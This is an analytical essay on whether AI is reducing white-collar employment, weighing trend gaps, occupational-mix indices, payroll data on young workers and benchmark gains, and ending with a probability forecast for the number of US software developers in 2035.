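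A gap of this kind is a forecast error. It compares the outcome with an extrapolation, which may be wrong for reasons unrelated to AI. The same calculation for clerical work in 1995 shows the problem. If the 1972–82 trend had continued, clerks would have had 17.4 percent of employment. They had 14.7 percent, so about 3.4 million clerical jobs were "missing". Measured against the 1982 share instead, 2.3 million were missing. The other 1.1 million count as missing only on the assumption that a trend that had already slowed would continue. An economist who blamed office computers for all 3.4 million would have overstated their effect by at least a third.

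The white-collar gap is sensitive in the same way. It equals about 4.7 percent of the current number of jobs and has built up over seven years. If the underlying annual growth rate had fallen by two-thirds of a percentage point after 2019, there would be no gap. A fall of a third of a point would halve it.

A fall in white-collar employment may have been coming even without AI. It peaked in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) points out that the decline began long before AI threatened wider job losses, and that output in these sectors kept growing. Rising productivity and weak growth in demand could have caused this without AI, as they did in factories.

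The other explanations are also incomplete. When firms undo a hiring boom, employment should return to its old path, but it has fallen well below that path. The end of the boom can explain the 700,000 white-collar jobs lost since April 2023 better than the 1.5 million missing ones. A general slowdown in the labour market does not explain the missing jobs either, since the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs in the same period.

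Holding the white-collar share of jobs at its April 2023 level gives the same shortfall as the Burning Glass path, about 1.5 million jobs, without extending the 2005–19 trend. According to Axios, the core white-collar sectors hold about 20 percent of American jobs. If the current 31.9 million white-collar jobs are that 20 percent, the share was about 21 percent in April 2023, and at that share there would now be 33.4 million. This estimate treats April 2023 as normal, although it was the top of a boom.

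The fall is unusual because finance, information and professional services have usually grown outside recessions, even though sectors often shed workers while the economy is healthy (Axios, *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine*, 2026). The white-collar share of employment has probably passed a turning point, but we can't tell from the size of the gap how much of that change AI caused.

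Gaps between employment and its past trend will become even less reliable. BLS projects that total employment will grow by about 0.3 percent a year until 2035, compared with 1.0 percent in the past decade, mostly because the labour force will grow slowly. An analyst who keeps extending the 2005–19 trend would count another 1.5 million white-collar jobs as missing about every seven years, even if white-collar work kept its share of total employment.

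### Is the mix of jobs changing faster than before?

If AI were already reshaping employment, the mix of occupations should be changing faster than it did in earlier waves of technology. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), using the dissimilarity index. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the occupational mix changed by about one percentage point more than it did over the same length of time when the internet was spreading. Much of that difference had appeared before ChatGPT's release.

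BLS's evaluations of its own projections also show the mix of jobs changing faster. For single occupations, the index for a forecast of constant shares, which equals the actual change in shares, was 7.9 between 2008 and 2018 and about a third higher, at 10.55, between 2014 and 2024. Most of that later decade came before generative AI, and it included a pandemic. Between 1988 and 2000, when personal computers and then the internet reached most offices, the index was 8.4, over twelve years rather than ten. That figure is slightly too low for a fair comparison because it covers only 338 occupations, and broader categories hide some movement.

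Metaculus forecasters expect the Yale measure of change in the occupational mix, counted from November 2022, to reach 8.7 percent in 2027 and 12.7 percent in 2030. If they are right, the mix will change more in the eight years to 2030 than BLS recorded for the ten years to 2024. However, the Yale and BLS figures come from different surveys, and sampling error raises the Yale measure because it counts chance differences between samples as changes in the mix.

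Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows 25,000 firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout the five years to April 2026. In November 2022 these firms employed 4.6 million workers whose occupations were known. The paper ranks more than 730 occupations by exposure to AI and splits them into five groups. Since November 2022, employment has grown by 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed group and 2.0 percent in the least exposed. All five groups have grown, but the two most exposed have grown most slowly, so their share of employment is falling.

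Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared worse. Their employment in the most exposed occupations has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year, or about 12 percent in all, while in the least exposed it has grown by 2.0 percent a year. Employment has fallen more in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI than in those where they work with it. Even so, at 3.8 percent a year, employment would take about eighteen years to halve. For half of entry-level jobs to vanish in five years, as Amodei thought possible, employment would have to fall by 13 percent a year.

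Economists disagree about whether AI caused the fall in employment among young workers. The Stanford note cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found the same pattern by age but no difference between firms that encouraged AI use and firms that did not. Lambert and Schindler trace the drop in junior hiring to occupations suited to remote work, and Tucker finds that some of the trends may have begun before ChatGPT. By contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI relative to other firms. Jobs exposed to AI also tend to be suited to remote work and sensitive to interest rates, so it will be hard to separate these causes by comparing occupations. Comparing firms is more promising, but the results so far conflict.

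Job advertisements also give mixed evidence. Irwin and Brown report that the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the whole economy. Fortune (2026), using figures from the consultancy PwC, reports that the number of early-career postings worldwide rose from 7.3 million in 2018 to 11 million in 2025. But a count also grows when a database covers more websites, so the share is probably the better guide.

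The Stanford sample includes only firms that existed throughout the five years, a weakness that bears on every forecast here. One Metaculus forecaster expects most displacement to come from new companies that build their work around AI and take several years to drive out the old ones. If that happens, a sample of surviving firms would leave out both the companies that closed and the new jobs in the companies that replaced them.

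### Does the historical record apply to AI?

The first argument against relying on the record is the speed of AI progress. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two other leading models.

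A rise like that can suddenly change an employer's decision about using AI. Suppose a firm has 100 projects that take a person 10 hours each, and checking an AI's attempt takes one hour. If the AI succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, the firm spends 100 hours on checking and 975 on redoing the failures, for a total of 1,075 hours, compared with 1,000 without AI. At 21 percent the total is 890 hours, and at 41.3 percent it is 687. Within about a year, using AI went from wasting time to saving almost a third of the hours. In the 1980s, by contrast, office systems usually recovered no more than half their cost in five years, which gave firms a good reason to wait.

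AI also differs in the breadth of jobs it affects. The word processor saved typing time but did little for a nurse or an engineer, and other office jobs were still growing when it reduced the number of typists. AI can do some of the work in many of the occupations that displaced clerks would once have entered. *Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on the Labor Market*, a review written for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, sets out the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory that automation displaces workers from some tasks, raises demand for labour in the remaining tasks by making production cheaper, and creates new tasks. Past forecasts of mass unemployment failed largely because they left out the last two effects. If AI can also learn the new tasks soon after they appear, the third effect could be much weaker than it was for Autor and colleagues' airplane designers and mental-health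 counsellors.

Forecasters' failures also make the record seem more reassuring than it is. The same review cites Webb, who compared the wording of patents with descriptions of occupations and found that occupations highly exposed to earlier software and industrial robots had large declines in employment and wages. Scores based on what inventions did had some success, even though guesses about future capability did poorly.

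The case for relying on the historical record is that AI may be able to complete a project well before employers cut jobs, if they cut them at all. According to Metaculus, only 15 percent of American workers used AI daily in May 2026, and its forecasters expect 52 percent to do so in 2030 and 67 percent in 2035. The Stanford researchers report that some recent surveys show workplace use falling. One forecaster points out that the number of photographic process workers took five years, from 2010 to 2015, to fall by half, even though digital cameras had made their work almost obsolete. Many jobs also include many small tasks that AI does badly and people still have to do. Cheaper services can also bring in more customers, although this saves jobs only when demand is elastic.

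Whether past delays in adoption are a good guide to AI depends largely on what caused them. Some came from the machines, which were expensive, unreliable or unable to share documents with one another. AI is improving quickly, which shortens delays of that sort. Other delays came from regulation, contracts, customers' preferences and managers' habits, and higher benchmark scores do little to shorten those. Lawyers and engineers have to sign for their work, while software developers mostly do not, and their employers already buy and test new tools routinely. The long wait between the first office computers and the fall in clerical work is therefore a reasonable guide for law and medicine, but a poor one for software.

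BLS has also understated declines, while people who reason from technical potential have predicted them too early, so averaging the two kinds of forecast may reduce the error. For clerical work's share of employment in 1995, BLS's projection implied 16.0 percent and Leontief and Duchin's implied 11.7 percent. The average, 13.9 percent, was closer to the actual 14.7 percent than either. One case proves little, but nothing in the record suggests that AI has removed either bias.

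### Software developers in 2035

Software development is the obvious occupation for a trial forecast because AI already does much of its core work and forecasters disagree widely about it. Developers held 1.69 million of 167.8 million jobs in 2023, or 1.0 percent, and BLS projected that this share would reach 1.14 percent by 2033. In Metaculus' *Software Developers*, one professional forecaster calls the occupation "#1 on the chopping block", and another doubts that excellent AI would eliminate it. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers* lists, among other factors, that cheaper software leads firms to start more projects and that large occupations have changed slowly.

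The forecast below follows the three-scenario procedure and assumes that the share in 2025 was still 1.0 percent. A plateau means a share between 0.95 and 1.05 percent in 2035, a continuation a higher share, and a reversal a lower one. The continuation scenario damps the trend by assuming half the gain that BLS projected.

The forecast puts the chance of a reversal at 45 percent, based on two starting points. Among clerical occupations in the census whose share had been rising, 27 percent lost share in the next decade. Metaculus's percentiles, combined with its median for total employment, imply about a 55 percent chance of a reversal, 16 percent of a plateau and 29 percent of continuation. The forecast is closer to Metaculus because young developers' employment has already fallen substantially in the Stanford data.

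Past declines in occupations suggest that a large reversal is less likely than Metaculus forecasters estimate. They give roughly a one-in-three chance that the number of developers will fall by a quarter or more in ten years, but the occupations that shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018 held only 9 percent of jobs at the start. The forecast here therefore assumes that a typical reversal cuts the occupation's share of jobs by a quarter, which leaves about a one-in-five chance that the occupation loses a quarter or more of its jobs.

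The table converts shares into jobs using an assumed total employment of 171 million in 2035, halfway between the BLS and Metaculus figures. The last column shows how much more software work customers would have to order for each outcome if 90 percent of employers adopted AI and it halved the labour they needed for the same amount of work.

| Outcome in 2035 | Probability (%) | Typical share of jobs (%) | Developers (millions) | Growth in software work needed (%) |
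|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 30 | 1.07 | 1.83 | 96 |
| Plateau | 25 | 1.00 | 1.71 | 83 |
| Reversal | 45 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 37 |
| Weighted average | | 0.91 | 1.55 | |

The weighted average is a loss of about 9 percent from the 1.70 million jobs in 2025, close to Metaculus's median. The last column shows how much the outcome depends on growth in software work. With AI saving that much labour, the number of developers holds up if the amount of software work grows by about 6 percent a year, and falls by a quarter if it grows by about 3 percent. Both rates are plausible, so even a forecaster who is confident about AI's abilities has little reason to be confident about the number of developers.

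The way jobs are counted could also mislead. Engineers who mostly direct AI agents may report themselves as managers, which would move their work to another occupation, as happened to typing when managers took it over from their secretaries. The employer survey that Metaculus uses to settle its questions leaves out the self-employed, so developers who go freelance would drop out of the count even if they did the same work. It would help to also count all computer occupations, which held 5.0 million jobs in 2023, or 3.0 percent of the total. If developers' share of jobs fell but the whole group's share held steady, the change would be more like the switch from tabulating machines to computers than a decline in computing work.

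Metaculus forecasters expect the number of developers to fall by only 1.4 percent by 2027 and 6.7 percent by 2030, so the total will give little early warning. Developers' share of the workforce in software companies should change sooner, because these companies adopt AI tools first, as banks and insurers did with office computers. If that share falls for three years running while the companies' sales grow, the 45 percent should rise to 60 or more.
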